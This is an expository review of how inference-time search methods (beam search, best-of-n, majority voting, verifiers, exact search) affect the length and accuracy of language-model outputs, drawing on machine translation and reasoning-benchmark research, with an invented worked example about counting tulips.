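# How Search at Inference Time Changes the Length and Reliability of Model Reasoning

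## How search picks one chain of reasoning out of many

Search at inference time means having a language model produce several pieces of reasoning for one question and using a rule to decide which to continue and which to return. Inference is the use of a model after its training has ended, so search doesn't change the model itself. Developers use search because it often raises the share of questions the model gets right. Depending on the rule, the returned reasoning can also be much shorter or much longer than what the model usually writes, and it can contain errors that are rare in ordinary output but happen to score well.

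### How a model writes and scores a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. A decoding algorithm picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the algorithm picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

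The probability of a whole text y, given a question x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products quickly become tiny, so programs add up logarithms instead:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens t

A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.4 and a log-probability of about −0.92. No token ever gets a probability of exactly 1, so each added token lowers the total, and a text always scores lower than its own opening. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) build on this property in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of machine translation. A common correction, length normalisation, divides the total by the number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne regard it as a practical heuristic with no justification in probability theory.

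Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) calls this text a reasoning trace and counts the final answer as its last step. Another common name is chain of thought.

In this invented example, a gardener plants three rows of four tulips and then three more, and a model is asked for the total. The model has produced four traces, and a verifier, a second program that estimates whether a solution is correct, has scored them. The scores are also invented.

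| Trace | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token | Verifier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −20 | −0.33 | 0.70 | 12 |
| B | 200 | −52 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 15 (correct) |
| C | 230 | −60 | −0.26 | 0.80 | 15 (correct) |
| D | 480 | −96 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 9 |

Trace A multiplies three by four and stops. Traces B and C also add the last three tulips. Trace D subtracts them, then repeatedly restates its result.

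A is truncated reasoning, which ends before giving the steps needed to support the answer. D is padded reasoning, which contains repeated or uninformative steps that make it longer. Token counts alone cannot establish either fault, because sixty tokens would be enough for a complete solution to the tulip question, and a hard problem may need all 480. Both faults occur in practice. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that searches against a verifier produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps and others that were only one or two steps long.

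### Writing a single trace

The simplest decoding algorithm is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. It doesn't always produce the most probable text. For example, one opening word might have probability 0.6 and a best continuation with probability 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a pair with probability 0.18, even though the other pair has probability 0.36.

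Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs give different traces. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature close to zero reproduces greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. A single sample for the tulip question could be any of the four traces, or a different one.

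The most probable text can differ a good deal from what a model typically writes. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical run is a near-even mix of heads and tails.

### Searches that discard unfinished reasoning

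Beam search over tokens tracks several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each text with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results by log-probability, and keeps only the best few. The number kept is called the beam width. Finished texts stay in the pool with their scores fixed, and the search stops once the best text in the pool is finished. Some shortcut like this is unavoidable because, as Stahlberg and Byrne note, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more possible texts of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

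The beam's width can change which trace the search returns. Suppose the four tulip traces are the only contenders, and their openings rank D, B, C, A at every length, the same order as their per-token averages. Greedy decoding, in effect a beam of width one, follows D and returns 9. A beam of width two or three drops A early. B finishes at −52 and stays in the pool until D's score falls below that, so the search returns B, which has the correct answer. A beam of width four keeps A, which finishes at −20. Soon after token 100, the scores of the three longer traces have all fallen below −20, and the search returns A.

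In machine translation research, a search error occurs when the search fails to find the output with the highest score. The beam of width three made this error when it missed A, which scores higher than B. A model error occurs when the scorer gives a worse output a higher score than a better one, as log-probability does here by ranking A above B. The wider beam removed the search error and exposed the model error. In machine translation, this combination even led to empty outputs.

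Beam search can also work on whole reasoning steps, such as lines of a calculation, usually using scores from a verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides learned verifiers by what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step in light of the steps before it. Verifiers can also be discriminative, outputting only a number, or generative, writing a critique from which a program extracts the score. Liu and colleagues report that generative verifiers typically select better than discriminative ones built on the same model, but usually score more slowly.

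A step score can mean two things. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution, so their PRM estimates whether the reasoning so far is correct. Under this meaning, repeating a true statement five times does not lower the score. Snell and colleagues had the model complete solutions from each step and used the results to train a PRM that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

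The evidence on which kind of verifier picks better solutions is mixed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels clearly beat those trained on outcome labels at picking one solution from 500, at every amount of training data. Uesato and colleagues found hardly any gap on easier school problems, where 14.8% of final answers were wrong with an outcome-label model and 14.1% with a step-label model. But their step-label model was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions, so this is weak evidence against step labels.

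Snell and colleagues' version of step-level beam search runs as follows:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each with the PRM.
3. Keep the best N/M.
4. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which gives N candidates again, and return to the scoring.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions and tries four continuations of each. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds. Another rule then chooses among the N remaining candidates. Here "beam width" means the number of partial solutions kept, though Snell and colleagues use it for M, the number of continuations.

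Greedy and beam search cannot return to a partial solution they have discarded. If the search keeps two of the four tulip openings, and the PRM rates those of B and C slightly below those of A and D, it cannot reach the answer 15, however well B and C would have scored once finished. Some other methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, can return to a path they had left. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues had a verifier select after every step and got 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers than when they ranked complete solutions. They tested one setup on one set of problems, so the result does not show that pruning always reduces accuracy.

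### Rules that choose among finished traces

The other family of procedures compares traces only after all of them have finished. Some of its rules need no verifier. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the highest total log-probability returns A, a truncated wrong answer. Normalising for length, by choosing the highest average log-probability per token, returns D, a padded wrong answer.

Best-of-n samples n complete outputs and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem and used a trained verifier to choose one. The paper also introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. On the tulip question, best-of-n returns D, which has the highest score, 0.90, and this time the model error is in the verifier. The way developers train verifiers makes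 such errors likely. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a training solution correct if its final answer was correct, and they acknowledge that this produces false positives, solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The distinction between search error and model error also applies to best-of-n. Four samples are a tiny part of what the model could write, so best-of-n almost certainly misses the text that the verifier would score highest. Raising n reduces that search error, but whether the result improves depends on how accurately the verifier judges the texts it scores highest.

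Weighted best-of-n adds up the verifier's scores for the traces that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* as a mixture of voting and verification. In the example, the scores for 15 sum to 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65, compared with 0.90 for 9 and 0.70 for 12. Because this rule chooses an answer but not a trace, Uesato and colleagues return the highest-scored trace with the winning answer, which here is B.

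Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for reasoning traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct traces tend to reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. In the example, 15 wins with two votes, and the other two answers get one each. To show reasoning as well, Uesato and colleagues' version picks a trace at random from those that gave the winning answer, so B and C are equally likely.

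Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace, and their results closely match the tulip example. Weighting by total probability gave an accuracy of only 59.9%. In the example, trace A has a probability of e⁻²⁰ against e⁻⁵² for B, roughly 80 trillion times as large, so one short trace outvotes all the others. Weights based on the average log-probability per token gave 74.1%, almost the same as a plain vote. In the example those weights range only from 0.72 to 0.82, and 15 wins again. Accuracy fell to 22.1% when they averaged these weights for each answer instead of adding them up. An average doesn't reflect how many traces agree, and in the example it makes D win.

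How much a verifier adds to a vote depends on the model and the verifier. Li and colleagues compared the three rules on GSM8K, with 100 samples per question from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Majority voting got 80.0% right, best-of-n with the verifier 65.9%, and weighted best-of-n 82.3%. With the weaker davinci model, best-of-n beat majority voting by 27.0% to 21.3%, and weighted best-of-n was again the best, at 30.6%. Uesato and colleagues found a smaller gain from weighted best-of-n, about one percentage point over best-of-n.

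Voting protects against mistakes that are rare or scattered across different answers, but it can fail when a model often skips the same step. If the tulip model produced two more traces like A, with the same answer and verifier score, the wrong answer, 12, would win the plain vote by three to two and the weighted vote by 2.10 to 1.65. Both forms of voting also need final answers that a program can match exactly, which is possible with numbers but usually not with essays.

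### Search on top of a learned length

Developers now also train reasoning models to write long traces, commonly through reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) treats such training as a separate category alongside search and decoding. Training sets the range of lengths that a model usually produces, and a search rule then favours the longer or shorter end of that range. Even the shortest of several traces can be long if the model usually writes thousands of tokens, so it is more useful to compare a searched trace with ordinary samples from the same model on the same question.

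## Machine translation: wider beams gave shorter and even empty translations

Much of what researchers know about beam width and output length comes from machine translation. Older, phrase-based systems built translations from stored phrase pairs and stopped only after covering the whole source sentence. They worked well with beams of 100 to 500. The neural systems that replaced them work like any language model and stop when the decoding algorithm picks the end marker, without checking whether the translation has covered the source.

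In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tried a range of beam widths on eight language pairs, using systems the University of Edinburgh had built for a 2016 evaluation campaign. In almost every case, quality fell beyond some width, which was 4 for Czech–English and around 30 for English–Romanian. They attribute the decline mainly to wider beams producing shorter translations.

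They measured quality with BLEU, the standard automatic metric of the period, which compares a system's output with human reference translations and gives a score from 0 to 100. BLEU first works out what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. These shares alone would favour very short output, because a system could score well with a few words that are almost certain to match. BLEU therefore multiplies their geometric mean by a brevity penalty, BP:

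BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where BP = min(1, e^(1 − reference length / output length))

Output at 90% of the reference length keeps 89% of its score, and output at half the reference length keeps 37%.

In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) found that BLEU gradually dropped in their Chinese-to-English system once the beam was wider than 3. They traced the shortening of translations to two effects that compound each other. First, a wider beam explores more candidates, so it finds the end marker earlier and produces shorter finished candidates. Second, among those finished candidates, the shorter ones have higher log-probabilities. They showed the second effect for a single sentence by plotting length against score for 242 finished candidates from a beam of 80.

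Murray and Chiang (2018) tested much wider beams in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. When they widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian–English system, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and the output shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%. The system returned an empty translation for 37.3% of the sentences.

The brevity penalty accounts for this entire drop. It is 0.89 for the narrow beam and 0.11 for the wide one, and dividing the scores by it gives about 28 and 34. So the words that the wide beam returned matched the references at least as well as before, presumably because many of them came from short, easy sentences, but the rest of the translation was missing. On sentences of up to ten words, the wide beam lowered the score by less than 2 points.

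The size of the effect varied widely between systems. Murray and Chiang's French–English system, which had little training data, lost more than 10 points between widths 10 and 200. The same design, trained on the same data in the opposite direction, lost only 1.5 points and did slightly better at widths 50 and 100 than at 10.

### Why an output of no words can win

A decoding algorithm can pick the end marker as the first token, which produces an empty translation. Suppose the model gives this choice a probability of 0.001, while it gives each of the twenty words in a good translation a probability of 0.7 and the end marker after them a probability close to 1. The good translation then has a probability of about 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008, so the empty one scores higher. With nineteen such words, the good translation would have a probability of about 0.0011 and would score higher than the empty one.

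Greedy decoding doesn't return the empty output here, because it takes the 0.7 word at the first step. Beam search can return it only if the beam is wide enough to keep it at that step, where it is ranked against every possible first word. A beam of ten drops it if ten first words have probabilities above its 0.001. A beam of 1,000 always keeps it, because the texts in the pool are mutually exclusive. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. The empty output's score then stays fixed while the scores of all unfinished texts fall.

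Murray and Chiang give a real example, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 0.00004. It ranked 622nd among the options at the first step, so a beam narrower than 622 would have discarded it there. By the third step, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one.

### Exact search

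Beam search can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it, which works as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its output. This is the score to beat.
2. Start from an empty text and extend it one token at a time, trying the end marker first at every point.
3. If the running total falls below the score to beat, abandon this opening and every text that begins with it, because further tokens can only lower the total.
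4. If a finished text exceeds the score to beat, record its score as the new one.
5. Go back to the last point with untried tokens and continue until none are left.

The text with the highest score when the search ends is the most probable one. Trying the end marker first often raises the score to beat early, so the search can abandon more openings. In the twenty-word example, the first token tried raises that score to 0.001, and fewer than 1,000 openings of any given length can exceed it.

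Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on a 2015 English–German news test of 2,169 sentences. Their system was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The beam of ten missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, and its output was usable only because of these misses. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still made search errors on 53.6% of sentences. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. This is consistent with how the probability is calculated, since a longer translation's probability is the product of more numbers below 1.

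Other network designs had the same problem. The most probable output was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network and 25.8% with a larger, highly optimised Transformer. Ruling out empty outputs did not help much, because they are the extreme case of a bias towards translations that are too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

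### Where the bias comes from

Murray and Chiang attribute this to the way these models distribute probability. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every step, so if the model gives an opening too much probability, later steps cannot correct this. They illustrate the problem with a toy model that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", the probability is split equally between "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", which leaves 0.2 for each phrase. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and is the most probable translation. Greedy search would miss it because it drops "an" at the first step.

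Nothing can follow the end marker, so an output that ends early loses no more probability. To keep search from choosing a wrong early stop, the model must give that stop a lower probability at the outset than the product of the probabilities of all the steps in a full translation. Murray and Chiang compare this to setting a budget for the whole sentence in advance.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, deny that this kind of bias, in its strict sense, applies to standard translation models. The toy model produces its first word before it has any information about the noun, but a standard translation model processes the whole source sentence before it produces anything. Murray and Chiang acknowledge the difference but point out that a model can still assign the wrong probability to an opening. Their account explains why an error in the end marker's probability does so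 much damage, but not why training leaves that probability too high.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found two causes of this problem. Their training data contained no empty translations, yet with a beam of 512 their German–English system returned empty output for 52.5% of 200 test sentences.

One cause of the empty translations is label smoothing, which trains the model with a target probability slightly below 1 for the correct token and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. In the German–English system, smoothing lowered the average log-probability of a reference token from −0.40 to −0.51, which lowers the total for a twenty-token translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty output scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it outscored the translation only with smoothing. But smoothing can't be the whole cause,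 because 43.0% of outputs were still empty without it.

The other cause is that sentences of every length share one end marker. Training a model to make this marker very likely after, say, 15 or 25 tokens also makes it more likely at lengths that never occur in training, including zero. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end marker, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The translations were still only 74% as long as the references, so much of the length bias remained.

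A rival explanation is noisy training data. Ott and colleagues (2018) pointed to training pairs in which the "translation" is a copy of the source, and to non-literal translations. Yang and colleagues reply that copies occur only in European datasets, and that non-literal translations occur everywhere but did not seem to harm phrase-based systems. However, phrase-based systems had to cover the whole source before stopping, and neural systems do not, which weakens this reply.

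An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that training data affect how often models produce empty translations. For each source length, they kept only the English–German training pairs with the most common target lengths. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20.0%, and keeping 50% reduced them to 1.0%. The filter probably removed faulty pairs as well as sound but unusual ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of ordinary variation in how people translate.

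Later work found that the share of empty outputs depends heavily on training choices. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that label smoothing usually makes the empty output more likely to outscore the translation found by beam search. Output layers that can set a token's probability to exactly zero make this much rarer. The paper points out that Stahlberg and Byrne's standard settings imply label smoothing, so their 51.8% figure partly reflects that choice.

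Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran exact search on several English–German systems in *Digging Errors in NMT*. The most probable output was empty for 64.7% of sentences with label smoothing and for 34.9% without it. It was empty for only 0.9% when the training data included machine translations of the training sentences. In normal use, the BLEU scores of these three systems were within 1.3 points of each other, so an ordinary test with a narrow beam would have shown little of this difference.

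### Is the most probable translation worth finding?

Eikema and Aziz argue instead that the empty outputs come at least partly from searching for the single most probable text, and that the models themselves may be sound. To test this, they drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from models that translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English.

The samples were about as long as the references, while beam search usually gave shorter translations. Empty samples were rare. Of the sentences set aside from the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% had at least one empty sample, depending on the language pair. Those sentences had about 1.2 empty samples per 1,000, roughly what a probability of 0.001 would produce. An output this rare can still be the most probable one, like the all-heads sequence in the coin example, because the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of translations.

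They conclude that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Stahlberg and Byrne's results suggest that this is overstated. When they restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for a beam of ten on the same sentences. So for that system, the most probable translation *of the right length* was a good one. The comparison covers only the 48.3% of the test set on which the slower, length-restricted search was practical, and a real system doesn't know the reference length. Even so, it indicates that much of the problem with the most probable output is its length. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues for judging a model by its whole distribution, but it examines why the most probable outputs can be bad and whether searching for probable text can still be useful.

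Yan and colleagues extended exact search to return the ten most probable translations of each sentence, then compared their order with a ranking by COMET, a learned quality metric. For standard Transformers, the agreement was close to chance. Among 200 random samples, the same models ranked good translations above bad ones clearly better than chance. The top-ten lists could include texts of very different lengths, so the length bias may explain part of this. But probability seems to be a better guide to quality across a broad range of outputs than among the few most probable ones, which a thorough search returns.

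Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one that most resembles the others. It works much like majority voting, but the texts don't have to match word for word. An empty sample resembles none of the others, so it is very unlikely to be chosen. They used METEOR, another automatic metric, to measure resemblance and to score the results. With 30 samples per sentence, the method averaged 28.8 on the test texts, against 28.6 for beam search. It did better on Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and worse on German (34.4 against 37.1). Later systems measure resemblance with learned metrics instead.

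### What a narrow beam rewards

If the most probable translation is so often bad, it is odd that a beam of five or ten works well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a score that beam search would maximise exactly, without any search errors. For greedy decoding, the score is:

log P(y | x) − λ Σ (uₜ − uₜ,min)², summed over all tokens t

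Here uₜ is the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the chosen token, uₜ,min is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the highest-scoring text is the one greedy search produces, and that a similar formula for sets of texts gives beam search.

The penalty is large for any text that contains a very improbable token, even if that token makes many later ones unnecessary. In the twenty-word example, the early end marker has a surprisal of 6.9 and the most probable first word has 0.36, so the squared difference is about 43. The full translation has no penalty if each of its words is the most probable at its step, so a λ of 0.006 is enough to give it the better score.

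Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis in cognitive science that people prefer sentences which spread information evenly. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal tended to have higher BLEU scores. Adding penalties that encourage even surprisal also prevented wide beams from harming translation quality. On 1,000 English–French sentences, plain beam search scored 36.42 BLEU at width 5 and 14.66 at width 500, while the best penalty kept the score at 36.35 at width 500. However, the two penalties that measure evenness most directly did worst. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because neither penalises high surprisal itself. If so, narrow beams may work well more because they discard any text containing a very improbable token than because they favour even text.

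### Length normalisation and word rewards

Developers had simpler repairs for short output. One was length normalisation, which in the twenty-word example gives the full translation −0.36 per token and the empty output −6.9 for its lone end marker. A word reward instead adds a constant γ for every token:

score = log P(y | x) + γ × (number of tokens)

Murray and Chiang tuned γ on a small set of sentences, raising it when the output was too short and lowering it when the output was too long. Both repairs rescued their Russian–English system:

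| Score used | BLEU, width 10 | BLEU, width 150 | BLEU, width 1,000 | Length against reference, width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

This is good evidence that short output was the main problem with wide beams in that system. But the best reward depended on the language pair, the amount of training data and the beam width. In the Russian–English system, the best reward fell from 0.72 at width 10 to 0.56 at width 1,000.

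A constant reward for each token can also make translations too long. With γ at 0.6, every token with a probability above 0.55 raises the score, so a text could gain by continuing with predictable words. Yang and colleagues tested rewards that stop at a length predicted from the source sentence. These kept the output at about 98% of the reference length, and BLEU kept rising as the beam widened from about 15 to about 40. Plain length normalisation in the same system left the output at only 88% to 89% of the reference length, partly because the search stopped too soon. A normalised score can still rise as a text grows, so the first finished candidate isn't necessarily the best. A stopping rule that allows for this added about 0.9 BLEU points.

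Koehn and Knowles had already found that length normalisation only partly solved the problem. It improved the best achievable score in five of their eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them, but quality still fell with wider beams.

Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation under exact search. Because an average score can rise as a translation gets longer, they could no longer abandon a partial translation as soon as it fell below a single score, so they kept a separate score to beat for each possible length. On the 48.3% of the test set used for this comparison, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without normalisation and 36.4 with it, while plain beam search with a width of ten scored 37.0. They take the remaining gap as a sign that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the model.

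A beam of ten with normalisation scored 36.3, practically the same as exact search, so the gap does not come from searching too thoroughly. Normalisation made thorough search harmless in this system, but it lowered the score by about 0.7 points with a narrow beam, whose translations already had the right length.

### Translation with large language models

It is less clear whether large language models show the effect when they translate, because developers now rarely use wide beams. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes widths of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient and notes that sampling is now more common for open-ended text. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the decline at larger widths as a limitation of beam search, and says production systems typically use widths of 4 to 10. *Salute the Classic* (2024),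 which revisits Koehn and Knowles's challenges with large language models, compares sampling with a beam of 5. Sampling scored lower on both BLEU and COMET, but the gap was smaller on COMET.

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, covered 124 target languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+, a large language model further trained for translation. The best beam width varied widely between target languages, which casts doubt on using one width for all of them. They tried only widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 because earlier work had found very wide beams ineffective. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), a system based on the pretrained model ByT5 gained little from widths above 4. These results don't show how a beam width of several hundred would affect these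 models. Researchers have since run a more direct test by searching for the exact most probable outputs of LLaMA models, a family of general-purpose language models.

A narrow beam can also cut a text short. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, that sometimes stopped in the middle of a word when the input was very short. The complete word had the better final score, but greedy and narrow-beam search could end on a fragment before reaching it. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 removed every such case from the set of short test inputs. These were search errors, whereas the empty translations of the earlier systems were model errors, so it is impossible to tell from a truncated output alone whether the beam was too wide or too narrow.

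## Searching for a language model's most probable reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each token lowers the trace's total log-probability. If the translation result carried over, a thorough search for a model's most probable reasoning would return very little reasoning, or none. Experiments on language models only partly support this prediction. The most probable output of a general-purpose model is often empty, but plain beam search has not generally shortened traces in tests on reasoning problems, which have used narrow beams.

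### Exact search on LLaMA models

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the exact most probable outputs of three 7-billion-parameter language models, given 1,000 short instructions from a public dataset. They used Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, with a memory-saving change that let it run on a single graphics processor. One model was the original LLaMA-7B, trained only to continue text. The other two, Alpaca and Guanaco, were versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions and chat.

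The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Yoshida and colleagues find the lower rates unsurprising because the data used to fine-tune Alpaca and Guanaco always contained full responses. For 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable output was instead a placeholder meaning "no output". LLaMA's often repeated the instruction, and Guanaco's was often a piece of it. Length normalisation may not remove these copies, because a copy can be as long as a good response.

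Most of the instructions for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. The most probable output was empty more often when the reference answer was long, even though the probability of an empty output fell or stayed about the same as answers got longer. A long answer can be written in many more ways than a short one, so each version gets a smaller share of the probability.

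These instructions were not reasoning problems, and the models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces, and the effect is stronger for long traces. Trace B in the tulip example has a log-probability of −52, or a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³. An empty answer that a model gave only once in a billion billion runs would still be far more probable.

### How rare noise can spoil the most probable output

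Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten bad outputs, picked at random. A model that learns this mixture exactly gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs are therefore the most probable when ε is above one third.

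A scientific abstract allows far more variation. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and the same ten bad outputs, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the most probable output to be good. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable output is bad, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion runs. This supports Eikema and Aziz's view that a sound model can have a bad most probable output.

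Yoshida and colleagues conclude instead that practitioners should keep searching, but only among outputs without the known fault. They ran exact search at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens on a translation model and a small story-writing model. When the length allowed a complete sentence, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant. They did not run this test on the LLaMA models, where fixing the length would not remove the copied instructions.

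They also describe a kind of noise that harms sampling but not search. If every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and the chance of it having none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Searching for probable text might similarly remove scattered errors from a long calculation, which is a reason to try it on reasoning despite the empty outputs.

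### Wider beams on mathematics and science questions

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search and several voting methods on eight open models with a reported 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Six were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and two were ordinary chat models. The questions came from three AIME problem sets and GPQA Diamond. AIME is a US high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, biology and chemistry.

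Accuracy fell or stayed flat as the beam widened. For R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply beyond a width of 2. It declined more gradually for the chat models, and stayed level or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. There are no beam results for DAPO-32B, one of the reasoning models.

Agarwal and colleagues also give results for a beam of eight and for a majority vote among eight samples. The table shows the five models for which they report total tokens for both methods. Dividing those totals by eight gives the average length of a trace.

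| Model | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA, beam | GPQA, vote | Tokens per trace, beam | Tokens per trace, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 26.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 6,300 | 4,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 66.7% | 13,400 | 13,300 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 12,400 | 11,200 |
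| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 4,100 | 4,500 |

Across the seven models with beam results and all four question sets, beam search did worse than voting in 24 of 28 comparisons and better in two. Many of the gaps are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 6.7-point gap there is two problems. Beam search and voting also differ in more than width, so the evidence that width itself does harm comes from the accuracy curves, not this table.

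Judging by the token counts, shorter output does not seem to have caused the decline. Four of the five models wrote traces of about the same length or longer under beam search. Only Qwen3-235B's were shorter, by about 8%, while its AIME 2024 score fell by 50 points. These averages could still include a mixture of very short and very long traces. But on the easier problems, every model's shorter traces were right more often than its longer ones, so making traces modestly shorter would not obviously lower accuracy.

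It is hard to say what did cause it, partly because Agarwal and colleagues describe their beam search in only one sentence, as keeping a set of high-probability partial texts and updating them as generation proceeds. They ran the models through the programming interface of DeepInfra, a commercial service, and used only methods that such an interface allows. They do not explain how they ran beam search through it, whether they normalised scores for length, or when the search stopped. These details matter because normalisation alone was enough to fix the widest beams in Murray and Chiang's translation system.

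Output limits may also have contributed. They ranged from 5,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B to 32,000 for several other models, and a trace that reaches its limit may not contain an answer. Repetition is another possible cause, since earlier researchers found that beam search made the language model GPT-2 repeat phrases. Repetition could also explain why some models used more tokens, but Agarwal and colleagues do not analyse the content of the beam-searched traces.

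### Accepting the first chance to stop

A different search produces much shorter traces, and they are often correct. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that reasoning models often continue after reaching the right answer. In one example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens but wrote another 452.

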